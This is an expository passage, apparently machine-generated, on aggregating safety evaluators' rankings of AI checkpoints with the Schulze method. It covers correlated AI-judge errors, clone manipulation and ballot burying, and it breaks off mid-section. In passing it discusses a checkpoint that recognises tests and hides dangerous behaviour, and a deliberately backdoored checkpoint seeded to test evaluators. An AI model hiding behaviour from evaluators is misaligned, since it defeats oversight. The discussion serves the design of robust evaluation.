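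With enough independent ballots, the Schulze method finds the true order under the Mallows model and any other noise model in which a ballot with fewer wrongly ordered pairs is always more likely. Caragiannis and colleagues extend this to some other measures of error, such as the total number of places by which a ballot misplaces the options. But all these results assume that there is one true order and that the ballots are independent. The broader ones also require the number of ballots to grow without limit, so they don't guarantee the true order from a panel of seven.

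The Schulze method can tolerate some shared error. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015) model voters who talk to each other. Each conversation produces a noisy estimate of every option's quality, and each voter ranks the options by a weighted average of the estimates from its conversations. The method still finds the true order in large networks, as long as no voter relies too heavily on one conversation. This is because voters with few contacts share errors with only a few others, and voters with many contacts average out most of the noise.

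This guarantee fails if everyone relies on one source. Procaccia and colleagues describe a network in which all the outer voters adopt the initial opinion of one central voter. Their ballots are then identical, so any reasonable rule that treats voters alike will return that opinion, even if it is wrong. A safety panel would have the same problem if all its members ranked the checkpoints by the same developer's test results.

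### How many votes is a panel worth?

Most panels fall somewhere between complete independence and exact copying. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many independent evaluators a panel of n is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Nine evaluators with r = 0.5 are worth 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

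The formula is exact for averages. If nine evaluators each estimate a quantity with equally large errors and an average correlation of 0.5, their average is as precise as that of 1.8 independent evaluators. For votes it is only a guide, because panels with the same r can have different majorities. Consider two panels of nine, whose members are each right 70% of the time:

- On a random half of the questions, all nine evaluators in the first panel copy a single verdict. On the other half they judge independently. The majority is right 80% of the time.
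- In the second panel, six evaluators always vote alike. The other three also always vote alike, independently of the six. The six decide every question, so the majority is right 70% of the time.

Both panels have an average correlation of 0.5 and therefore 1.8 effective votes. Anyone assembling a panel should check which evaluators share errors as well as the average correlation, because a bloc that holds a majority makes the other votes irrelevant.

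### Copies of an evaluator can change the winner

A bloc doesn't need a majority to change a Schulze result. In the smallest panel that can settle a cycle, three evaluators vote ABC, two vote BCA and two vote CAB, and A wins. If the panel adds two AI judges that are copies of a CAB evaluator with slightly reworded instructions, and both vote CAB, then C wins, although the CAB bloc has only four of the nine votes.

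| Link | Original seven | With two copies |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 to 2 | 7 to 2 |
| B over C | 5 to 2 | 5 to 4 |
| C over A | 4 to 3 | 6 to 3 |
| Weakest link | C over A | B over C |
| Schulze order | A, B, C | C, A, B |

C moves from last place to first, although nobody has learned anything new about the checkpoints. Even one copy would make A and C tie for first.

The Schulze method protects a result against near-duplicate checkpoints, but not against near-duplicate evaluators. No rule that uses only anonymous ballots could protect against them, because two independent laboratories might also have tested the checkpoints and voted CAB, and their ballots would be real evidence. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the panel has to find out how the evaluators reached them.

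### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

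The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. With independent judges who had the same individual error rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Part of this correlation could arise because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli's 94% prediction already allows for difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, and this adjustment explained only 7% of the shortfall. Finer measures explained more but left at least 66% of the shortfall unexplained on every dataset. Some "errors" may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. However, even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

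Newer judges also repeat each other's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a different kind of judge that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no explanation. They took 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria, such as the quality of an essay's grammar. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For a second judge of Jev's type, the figure was 87%, compared with 48%.

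Many of these cases were contentious, though. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on cases rated by several people, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions that the judges weren't given, which would make all the judges differ from the human labels in the same direction.

Correlated judges can still be useful together. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and instructions, to label products for online shops. They counted as only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A panel therefore benefits from a few distinct judges but gains very little from the rest. Kohli's first five judges provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine.

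Human raters seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per question were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But this comparison favours the humans, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the annotators' most common one, so that answer could never be wrong.

Human raters also disagree often. In six of the datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, one rater's grade matched the rounded average of the others between 51% and 73% of the time. AI agents seem more uniform. Low and colleagues found that agents on the Habermolt platform tended to express similar opinions even when they spoke for different people. None of these studies measured shared errors among institutes that rank checkpoints by safety, so a panel can't simply use their values of r.

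### Do judges favour models like themselves?

An AI judge may prefer text that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges didn't need to be told which answer was their own.

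Other measurements found little or no such favouritism:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Each judge's win rate for its own family with other judges' win rates for that family | +3.8, +2.6 and −2.8 percentage points for three families |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) | Scores for the judge's own family, after removing differences in difficulty and quality | No detectable effect for three families |
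| *CAREBench* (2026) | Failure rates on a child-safety test under different judges | No strong pattern |

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. A judge that ranks its own model first may be biased, or its model may have written the best answer. The studies try to tell which is true by comparing the judge with other judges or with people. But comparing AI judges with each other can't detect a preference they all share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment and finds a shared preference for model-written text, but no detectable extra preference for the judge's own model.

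When a panel compares checkpoints of one model, a judge from the same family should favour them all about equally, which doesn't affect their order. The danger is greater if the developer trained one checkpoint on the judge's answers or with the judge's scores as a reward, because that checkpoint would have learned to give answers the judge rates highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, so replacing the judge with one from another family may not remove the bias.

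### Common causes outside the judges

People and organisations can also share errors when something outside them misleads the whole panel.

| Common cause | How it can mislead everyone | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The same tests | A gap in the tests hides the same danger from each evaluator | An evaluator that writes its own tests |
| The same briefing | Evaluators look for the dangers that the developer mentioned | An evaluator that gets access but no briefing |
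| The same employer | Colleagues share habits and a stake in the release date | An evaluator with no stake in the release |
| A checkpoint that detects tests | It behaves well whenever it recognises one | Records of real use, or tests that closely resemble real use |

The last cause is especially serious because a checkpoint that recognises tests and hides dangerous behaviour may rank above one that shows the same behaviour openly. If a checkpoint has a 20% chance of fooling every evaluator this way, the panel will misjudge it at least 20% of the time, no matter how many evaluators are added.

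### Which remedies help?

**A panel can give each model family one ballot** by combining all the judges built on that family into one evaluator. In the example with two copied judges, this would remove the copies' extra votes and put A back in first place. It also stops anyone from gaining votes by rewording a judge's instructions.

But giving each family one vote doesn't make the remaining votes independent. In Kohli's experiment, the average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93. Family made a larger difference in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a judge from a new family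 helped more than adding a new set of instructions. Whoever runs the panel should define the families before seeing the ballots, because the grouping can determine the winner.

The Schulze method can give more accurate evaluators more weight if the support for a link is the total weight of the evaluators behind it. If evaluators are independent and each is right about any pair with a known probability p, weighting each by ln(p/(1 − p)) gives the best evidence on that pair. An evaluator with p = 0.9 then counts more than five times as much as one with p = 0.6.

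These weights may add little when judges share errors. Weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers raised the score of Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.2%. *CAREBench* reports a larger benefit, with agreement between the judges and human annotators rising from 0.50 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Estimating judges' reliability without known answers is riskier. A standard method, Dawid–Skene, infers reliability from patterns of agreement among their answers. On Kohli's main dataset, it reduced accuracy to 70.7%, because judges that make the same errors can look reliable. A panel that weighted evaluators by how often they agreed with the majority would have the same problem.

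Weights can also correct for groups that are underrepresented among the evaluators. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) weights human raters by their chance of selection for a panel that matches the adult population of the United States. This makes the raters more representative, but it can't reveal an error that the whole population shares.

A panel can also give each of k similar evaluators a weight of 1/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between their errors, so that together they count for their number of effective votes. In the example with copies, if the errors of the copied evaluator and its two copies had a correlation of 1, each of the three would count for a third of a vote and A would win. If the three were similar but not identical, A would win for any r above 0.25 and C for any r below it. The result would then depend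 on r, which is hard to measure from a handful of cases.

Small changes to an AI judge don't make it independent of the other judges. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the judges' output more random, but the panel remained equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased their shared errors and lowered that number to 1.94. Jev's different design didn't prevent shared errors either.

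A panel should therefore look for evaluators that use different evidence, such as experts who attack the checkpoint by hand, researchers who study its internal workings and teams that analyse records of real use. Adding one evaluator whose errors were unrelated to those of Kohli's nine judges would raise the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to about 2.6 if all ten had equal weight. It would raise it to about 3.2 if the nine judges were weighted as 2.18 votes in total and the new evaluator as one. Kohli's last four judges together added only 0.22 votes.

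A panel can test its evaluators by including cases with known answers. For example, the developer could train one checkpoint to give dangerous help after a secret phrase and mix it in with the real candidates. If all the evaluators rank that checkpoint first, they share a blind spot that no voting rule could have revealed.

Seeded cases also let the panel estimate accuracy and correlation, but only with many cases. Kohli's estimates became stable after about 200 questions. A panel can easily give an AI judge 200 prepared conversations, but an institute that spends weeks on each checkpoint may manage only one or two seeded checkpoints. Seeded cases cover only dangers somebody thought of, and evaluators that recognise them may treat them differently.

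### Real agreement and shared error

Good evaluators should often agree, so agreement alone isn't a warning sign. Two evaluators that are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of questions even if their errors are independent. Agreement rises to 100% if one evaluator always copies the other, even if both are right only 70% of the time. The problem is shared mistakes, which can be detected only on questions with known answers.

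Without known answers, the panel can ask each evaluator what evidence it based its ranking on. If one institute ranks A above B because B gave its testers working malware, and another because B misled users in a trial, they have separate reasons for the same order. If both cite the same table of test results, their rankings count as only one piece of evidence. The panel can then ask one of them to repeat the comparison with its own tests. If the agreement is real, the order should stay the same, but an error that came from the shared tests probably won't reappear.

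When evaluators agree because they hold the same values, there may be no error to find. Five colleagues might all consider helping with cyberattacks worse than dishonesty, and each might apply that standard correctly. When the panel chooses its members, it should decide whether that view deserves five votes.

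## Can an evaluator or a developer manipulate the result?

Both can manipulate the result, a developer by choosing which checkpoints the panel compares and an evaluator by choosing how to rank them. A developer may want a particular checkpoint to win because it is cheaper to run or more capable than the others, and an evaluator may have a favourite too. A developer whose safety team sits on the panel can influence both the choice of checkpoints and the rankings.

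### Entering many copies of one checkpoint

In 1969 a newly merged Canadian city voted on its name. Schulze recounts that opinion polls favoured "The Lakehead" over "Thunder Bay", but the ballot also offered "Lakehead". Supporters split between the two similar names, and "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for "Lakehead" and 8,377 for "The Lakehead".

Under other rules, adding a copy of a candidate helps that candidate. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the Borda count. If 62 voters prefer A to B and 38 prefer B to A, A wins. If someone adds a copy of B that every voter ranks just below B, B beats A by 138 points to 124.

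The Schulze method prevents both effects when the copies are clones, meaning that no evaluator ranks another checkpoint between two of them or level with one of them. Schulze proves that the method is independent of clones. If a developer replaces checkpoint D with ten clones, one of the ten comes first (alone or in a tie) exactly when D would have, and the other checkpoints keep their order.

When ten copies replace D, anyone who ranked A above D ranks A above all ten copies, so each copy has the same links to outside checkpoints as D had. An old path through D can therefore go through any copy instead. A new path may visit several copies, but replacing everything from the first copy to the last with D gives an old path that is at least as strong. So the path strengths between outside checkpoints, and between them and the group, stay the same.

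This guarantee doesn't determine which copy wins. Suppose the near-duplicates A1 and A2 replace A in the panel's votes of 3 ABC, 2 BCA and 2 CAB, and four of the seven evaluators prefer A1 to A2. The direct link from A1 to A2 and the path A2 → B → C → A1 both have a strength of 4, so the two copies tie for first place. Schulze's fuller version of the method, which includes tie-breaking, orders near-duplicates as if they were the only candidates, so A1 would win.

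A tie-breaker can also undo the protection. In the panel of five that voted 2 ABC, 2 CAB and 1 BCA, A and C tied under the Schulze method, and A won the Borda count by six points to five. If the developer adds a copy of C that every evaluator ranks just below C, A and C still tie, but C wins the Borda count by ten points to eight.

### Checkpoints that are only roughly alike

Near-duplicates must sit together on every ballot, and real checkpoints may not. Schulze gives an example with 13 voters, in which a new option, E, is a slightly worse version of A:

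| Number of evaluators | Original ballot | Ballot with E |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACDB | AECDB |
| 2 | BCDA | BCDAE |
| 4 | BDAC | BDAEC |
| 2 | CDAB | CDABE |

On the original ballots, A wins and B loses to every other checkpoint by 7 to 6. When E is added, all 13 evaluators rank it below A, 11 of them directly below. The last two put B between A and E, so B beats E by 8 to 5. This opens the path B → E → C → D → A with a strength of 8. A's strongest path to B still has a strength of 7, so B wins. A developer that entered E alongside A would therefore have made A lose to B. If the last two evaluators had voted CDAEB, A would still have won.

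Pierczyński and Szufa (2024), in *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances*, show that a party can lose under the Schulze method by running two candidates instead of one. In their example, Adam and Alice belong to the same party, and Bob is their rival. Bob wins, although 95% of voters rank Adam and Alice next to each other. If Adam withdraws, Alice beats Bob by 51% to 49%.

Measurement error can separate identical checkpoints in the rankings. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one checkpoint against an equally safe rival, and the evaluators can't tell any of them apart, so their rankings are random. With a fair tie-breaker, all 11 entries are equally likely to win, so the rival's chance falls from one in two against a single copy to one in eleven. The theorem doesn't apply because random rankings can place the rival between copies.

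Public leaderboards have a similar problem. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt and chooses between two anonymous answers. The site then fits a single quality score for each model, according to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

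If a developer tested 27 equally good variants and reported only the best score, that score would on average be about two standard errors too high, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. A developer could do the same with a safety panel by running the panel's AI judges on many checkpoints beforehand and entering only the one that did best. The Schulze method can't correct for this because it uses only the rankings of models that were entered.

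### A guarantee that is hard to see

Berker and colleagues asked whether people can easily see that a rule is independent of clones, or near-duplicate candidates. They call a rule "obviously" independent if it can eliminate candidates one at a time so that, whenever a clone drops out, the steps so far look as if it had never taken part. Instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs pass this test. The Schulze method fails because it has no natural rounds and its winner depends on a full table of path strengths.

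This result doesn't weaken the theorem, but a developer that doesn't believe the guarantee might hold back a good checkpoint for fear of splitting its support. Berker and colleagues proved their result mathematically and didn't test whether people find the Schulze method harder to trust. A panel can help by recounting the ballots without the suspected copies and publishing both results.

### Other entries can change the winner

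When three evaluators rank the models ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB, the Schulze method chooses A. If the developer withdraws B, C beats A by 4 to 3, even though no evaluator has changed how they rank A against C. A developer could therefore withdraw B to make C win, or enter B to make A win.

This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in Arrow's theorem that the order of A and C should depend only on how evaluators rank those two. Only a dictatorship can meet all of Arrow's conditions, so switching to another rule won't remove the problem entirely.

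The Schulze method limits which entries can affect the result. If every checkpoint in a leading group beats every checkpoint outside it, adding or removing an outsider doesn't change the order within the group, so a developer can't change the winner by adding checkpoints that lose to all the leaders. B affects the result in the panel of seven because it beats C.

Schulze also proves that if there are at least three checkpoints and the sole winner drops out, the second-placed checkpoint can't end up alone in last place. This is useful if someone finds a serious flaw in the winner after the count.

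### Burying a rival

An evaluator can bury a strong rival by ranking it lower than it honestly deserves. Suppose three evaluators honestly rank the checkpoints BAC, two ABC and two CAB. A beats both rivals, but the three who prefer B can change that:

| Ballots | A and B | B and C | C and A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 3 BAC, 2 ABC, 2 CAB | A wins 4–3 | B wins 5–2 | A wins 5–2 | A |
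| Three bury A: 3 BCA, 2 ABC, 2 CAB | A wins 4–3 | B wins 5–2 | C wins 5–2 | B |
| Two others then bury B: 3 BCA, 2 ACB, 2 CAB | A wins 4–3 | C wins 4–3 | C wins 5–2 | C |

In the second row, the dishonest ballots create a majority cycle, and the method drops A's win over B because it is the weakest in the cycle. B becomes the sole winner only if all three dishonest evaluators bury A. If only two do, A and B tie, and if only one does, A still wins. Nobody could tell from the ballots alone that the cycle is false, since seven honest evaluators could have cast the same ones.

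The third row shows what happens if A's two supporters expect the trick and retaliate by burying B. C then beats both rivals, even though five of the seven evaluators honestly consider it the worst checkpoint.

Burying is also risky for evaluators who don't know the other ballots. Suppose the three who honestly prefer BAC all vote BCA, while each of the other four is equally likely to cast any of the six possible ballots. Comparing the result with honest voting in all 1,296 cases gives:

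| Effect of burying A | Cases |
|---|---|
| No change to first place | 1,182 |
| B wins alone instead of A | 6 |
| A and B tie instead of A winning | 16 |
| B and C, with or without A, tie instead of A winning | 28 |
| C wins alone, which it would not have done otherwise | 64 |

Burying is nearly three times as likely to make C the sole winner as to bring a clear improvement. Evaluators who had seen the other ballots could bury A only when it helped. Real ballots aren't random, so evaluators who know each other's standards will be better able to guess when burying will help.

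### Leaving rivals unranked

An evaluator can also leave a rival off the ballot on purpose, which looks the same as an honest gap. Suppose five evaluators honestly rank the models BAC, two rank them ABC and four rank them CAB. A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4. If the first five rank only B, their ballots no longer count for A over C, so C beats A by 4 to 2.

The result now depends on how the panel measures the strength of links. A's win over B has the smallest margin, so the method drops it under margins, and B wins. Under winning votes, C's win over A is the weakest because only four evaluators support it, so A still wins. Margins is the best of the four measures for handling missing tests, but in this example evaluators can also benefit under it by withholding preferences.

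Requiring complete ballots would stop this tactic, but the same five evaluators could then vote BCA, and B would win under every measure. A panel can check a "not tested" mark against its records of who had access to each checkpoint, but it can't easily check whether an evaluator who ranks A and C as tied really found them equal.

### When an honest ballot helps the wrong side

Even an evaluator that ranks the models honestly can harm its favourite by voting. This is one form of the no-show paradox, in which a voter would get a better result by not voting.

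In one of Schulze's examples, 19 voters rank six options, and A wins. Two more voters then rank the options AEFCBD. D now wins, although both new voters rank A first and D last.

This happens because of the lower rankings on their ballots. Before they voted, the path D → E → F → A had a strength of 10, because only ten voters ranked E above F. Both newcomers also rank E above F, which raises that link and the whole path to 12. They also strengthen A's direct link to D, but only from 9 to 11. A's strongest path to D before they voted used the link from B to C, which stays at 11 because both newcomers rank C above B. D therefore now beats A by 12 to 11.

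This can't happen to a sole winner when there are three checkpoints and every ballot is complete. In that case, the Schulze winner is the checkpoint whose worst head-to-head margin is best. A new ballot that ranks A first improves both of A's margins by one, and no other checkpoint's worst margin can improve by more than one.

*Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) used simulations to measure how often adding ballots hurts the alternative they rank first under various voting rules. This became significantly more frequent as the number of alternatives grew. A panel choosing among three checkpoints is therefore less likely to encounter the problem than one choosing among ten.

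*Split Cycle* (2020) points out that the Schulze method also fails a related test, negative involvement, under which an added ballot should never make its last choice win. Its objection is that an honest ballot against a checkpoint shouldn't count in the checkpoint's favour. Evaluators might also stay away for tactical reasons, but the paper doesn't object to that, since every reasonable voting rule rewards some kind of strategic behaviour. Failing this test is a serious flaw for a safety panel, because two extra ballots ranking D last could lead to its release.

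### Is manipulation hard to calculate?

Computer scientists have studied whether making successful manipulation hard to calculate can protect a voting rule. The Schulze method offers little protection of this kind. A group that knows everyone else's ballots can use the fast check from *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, which also helps a panel with missing ballots. Parkes and Xia proved in 2012 that the corresponding problem for ranked pairs is NP-hard.

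Such hardness would hardly matter in a panel of seven, because it describes how the work grows as elections get larger, and a small election may still be easy to search completely. With five checkpoints, there are 120 possible ballots without ties, so three colluding evaluators can cast 295,240 different combinations, ignoring who casts which ballot. Calculating the path strengths takes 60 checks per combination, or about 18 million in total, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

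With three checkpoints, evaluators trying to manipulate the result could find their best ballots with pencil and paper. They would need to know the other ballots, so keeping the ballots secret protects a small panel better than complexity does.

### Which safeguards are worth having?

Fixing the list of checkpoints before anyone tests them stops a developer from adding or withdrawing an entry once it can guess the result. If the panel plans to exclude checkpoints that fail a basic safety test, it should also set the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, in the example with the panel of seven, whoever sets the mark could make C win by excluding B.

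A fixed list doesn't show what the developer tried beforehand. The panel should therefore ask for a record of every checkpoint the developer tested with the same evaluators or AI judges. It can then retest the chosen checkpoint with new prompts, so that a lucky first score doesn't count.

Limiting each developer or team to one entry would prevent flooding, but it could exclude the best checkpoint. Pierczyński and Szufa simulated elections in which two alliances with ten candidates between them each put forward one. They used the older rule that picks the option whose worst defeat is mildest, which Schulze reports agrees with his method in almost 99% of random simulations. The table shows how often a losing alliance could have won with a different candidate:

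| How voters form their rankings | All voters choose the representatives | Only each alliance's supporters choose |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| By closeness in two dimensions | 1.6% | 17.7% |
| By closeness in three dimensions | 1.7% | 11.3% |

A team that picks its own entry is closer to the case in the last column. A limit of two or three entries may be a reasonable compromise, especially since each additional checkpoint takes more testing time and makes gaps in the ballots more likely.

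**Sealed ballots** are the best protection against burying, because they make it harder to tell when the tactic will work. Each evaluator should submit its ballot before seeing any other, and the panel should open them all together. Sealing doesn't stop evaluators from privately agreeing on their votes. An evaluator that discovers a serious danger should still report it immediately, and the panel can share the finding while keeping the rankings secret.

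Publishing the ballots afterwards lets outsiders recount them and check whether removing any one checkpoint changes the winner. But a developer that had pressured or paid an evaluator could also check that the evaluator voted as agreed. Removing the names may not prevent this, because ten checkpoints can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders, and the developer could ask for an unusual order in the lower places and look for it. If evaluators depend on the developer for contracts or access, the panel should give the named ballots to an independent auditor and publish only the support table and path strengths.

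Requiring written reasons makes burying harder to hide. An evaluator that ranks A below C should have to submit test results that justify this with its sealed ballot, so that a reviewer can compare the ranking with the evidence. An evaluator could still choose tests on which A does badly, so evaluators should also write down their test plans before they get access to the checkpoints.

A panel that can take only a few precautions should start with the fixed list and sealed ballots, which require almost no effort. Written reasons take more work but also help the panel find out whether evaluators relied on the same evidence. Full publication is worth adding only if the evaluators are independent enough to withstand pressure from the developer.

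## Would another way of combining rankings do better?

Another rule would suit some panels better. The alternatives differ mainly in what they minimize, such as the worst defeat, the total number of overruled preferences or the average place on the ballots. The rules that work from majorities nearly always pick the same winner among three checkpoints, but with four or more they can pick different winners when the majorities form a cycle.

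### Seven rules, one set of ballots

Besides the Schulze method, a panel might consider six rules:

- **Minimax** picks the checkpoint whose worst head-to-head defeat is mildest.
- **Ranked pairs** goes through the majorities from strongest to weakest. It locks each one into the order unless that would complete a cycle with majorities it has already locked.
- **The Kemeny rule** picks the order with the fewest disagreements, counting one for each evaluator and each pair of checkpoints that the evaluator ranks the other way.
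- **The Borda count** ranks checkpoints by their average place on the ballots.
- **Bradley–Terry** fits a strength score s to each checkpoint, so that the chance of an evaluator ranking A above B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.
- **Maximal lotteries** gives each checkpoint a probability instead of a place. It chooses the probabilities so that no other lottery would beat this one by a positive margin on average.

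The panel of 21 evaluators shows how much these rules can differ. Eight of them voted ACDB, two BADC, four CDBA, four DBAC and three DCBA. The majorities, from strongest to weakest, are D over B (19 votes), C over B (15), A over C (14), B over A (13), C over D (12) and D over A (11).

| Rule | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze | D, A, C, B | Strongest paths |
| Minimax | D wins | D's worst defeat has 12 evaluators behind it; every other checkpoint's has at least 13 |
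| Ranked pairs | A, C, D, B | The three strongest majorities, plus C over D |
| Kemeny | A, C, D, B | 48 disagreements, against 50 for the Schulze order |
| Borda | D, C, A, B | Average places of 2.1, 2.4, 2.5 and 3.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | D, C, A, B | Fitted strengths |
| Maximal lotteries | D 64%, A 27%, C 9% | Margins between the three leaders |

Ranked pairs keeps four of the six majorities. It first locks in D over B, C over B and A over C. B's win over A would complete a cycle, so the method rejects that win and places A above B. It then locks in C over D and rejects D's win over A, which would also complete a cycle.

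The main dispute is whether A or D should win. Eleven of the 21 evaluators prefer D to A. A has the most first places, eight to D's seven, but seven evaluators rank A last and none rank D last. Neither choice is a mistake, because the rules use different criteria to pick a winner from the same ballots.

Schulze gives an example with 97 voters and six options in which the methods disagree even more. Minimax elects C, the Schulze method elects B, ranked pairs elects F, and the river method, which is similar to ranked pairs but keeps at most one defeat for each option, elects D.

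### Why the choice matters from four checkpoints upwards

Suppose there are three checkpoints and all the margins differ. If one checkpoint is a Condorcet winner, the Schulze method, minimax and ranked pairs all choose it. Otherwise the majorities form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose C's win over A is the weakest.

- The Schulze method discards C's win over A, so A comes first.
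- Minimax also picks A. Each checkpoint has exactly one defeat, and A's is the mildest.
- Ranked pairs locks the two stronger majorities, A over B and B over C, and rejects the third.

The Kemeny rule gives the same winner too, since overruling the weakest majority creates the fewest extra disagreements. The Schulze method, ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule also give the same complete order. Minimax may give a different order because it compares only each model's worst defeat, so it can put C second even though B beats C.

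Switching between these rules doesn't help a small panel break a tie, either. If two evaluators vote ABC, two vote CAB and one votes BCA, the majorities for B over C and C over A are equally strong. Ranked pairs gives ABC or CAB, depending on which of these two majorities comes first. The Kemeny rule ties the two orders because each has the same number of disagreements with the votes. Minimax ties A with C, as the Schulze method does.

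With four or more checkpoints, the rules can disagree even when all the majorities differ in strength. Schulze measured how often they do in a million simulated elections for each number of options:

| Checkpoints | Schulze and minimax pick the same winner | Schulze and ranked pairs | Ranked pairs and minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
| 7 | 91.9% | 70.5% | 63.7% |
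| 10 | 92.3% | 58.2% | 52.9% |

Schulze made these elections deliberately difficult by requiring each to contain a cycle through all the options, so none had a Condorcet winner. He chose the remaining majorities at random and then put their strengths in a random order, with no two majorities equally strong. The rates therefore show how often the rules agree when a panel's rankings produce this worst kind of cycle. They give little indication of how often the choice of rule will make a difference to a panel.

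In simulations by Wright in 2009, which Schulze also reports, the Schulze method and ranked pairs agreed much more often, choosing the same winner in 98.5% of elections with four options and 90.0% with seven. Many of those elections probably had a Condorcet winner, which both rules always choose. With four checkpoints and no equal majorities, the two rules can disagree only if all four belong to one cycle. If a tenth of panels had such a cycle, and the 86.6% agreement rate applied to them, the two rules would choose different winners in about one panel in 75.

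Schulze sees his method's close agreement with minimax as a reason to prefer its winner, because minimax keeps the winner's worst defeat as small as possible. This argument is persuasive only to a panel that shares that aim. The simulations don't include a true order of quality, so they can't show which rule is right more often.

### When a panel needs the whole order

Ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule have an advantage when a panel needs more than a winner. The panel might want to send the best three checkpoints for further testing, or have a replacement ready if the first choice fails a late test.

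In the panel of 21, the Schulze method ranks D above C because of the path D → B → A → C. The middle step of that path is B's win over A, but the final order puts A above B. The method therefore relies on the majority for B over A to rank D above C, but overrules that same majority when it ranks A and B. This is consistent with the definition of a beatpath win, which considers one pair at a time, but it may be hard to defend to the evaluators who preferred C to D.

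Ranked pairs avoids this. It rejects a majority for X over Y only if stronger majorities that it has already locked form a chain from Y to X, and the final order respects every locked majority. In the order A, C, D, B, it overrules B's win over A because of the chain A → C → B, and D's win over A because of the chain A → C → D. Both chains run down the order.

The difference matters in practice when a developer withdraws a checkpoint late. Suppose the developer withdraws B, which the Schulze method ranked last. The remaining majorities are A over C by 14, C over D by 12 and D over A by 11. The method now drops D's win over A, and its order changes from D, A, C to A, C, D, with A replacing D as the winner.

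Under ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule, removing the first or last checkpoint never changes the order of the others, as long as the result has no ties. For the Kemeny rule, if the remaining checkpoints had a better order, putting the removed checkpoint back at the top or bottom of it would give fewer total disagreements than the ranking the rule chose. For ranked pairs, the chain that justifies overruling a majority runs only through checkpoints ranked between the two it connects, so it never passes through the first or last checkpoint.

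Removing a checkpoint from the middle can still reorder the others. Without C, D beats both A and B, so ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule would move D from third place to first. A panel that uses either rule still needs a fixed list of entries.

When all the majorities differ in strength, ranked pairs also gives a complete order, while the Schulze method guarantees a single winner but may leave models tied for lower places.

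The Kemeny rule also has a statistical justification. Under the Mallows model, where p is an evaluator's chance of getting a pair right, each disagreement with the true order reduces the probability of the ballots, multiplying it by (1 − p)/p. The order with the fewest disagreements therefore makes the ballots most likely. With p = 0.7, the 21 ballots are (7/3)², or about 5.4, times as likely under the true order A, C, D, B as under D, A, C, B. A panel that believes its evaluators are independent and measuring the same thing has good reason to prefer the Kemeny order.

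That argument is weak if the evaluators care about different dangers. Adding near-duplicates of a model can also change the winner under the Kemeny rule. In the panel of seven that voted 3 ABC, 2 BCA and 2 CAB, the rule ranks A first, because overruling C's win over A adds only one disagreement with the evaluators, while overruling B's win over C adds three. If A is replaced with four near-duplicates, overruling C's wins over them adds four disagreements, so the rule overrules B's win over C instead, and C comes first. The team behind A would have lost first place by entering more versions of it. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method don't have this problem.

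### What speaks for the Schulze method

Schulze compares his method with its rivals on a long list of properties. These seven matter most to a panel:

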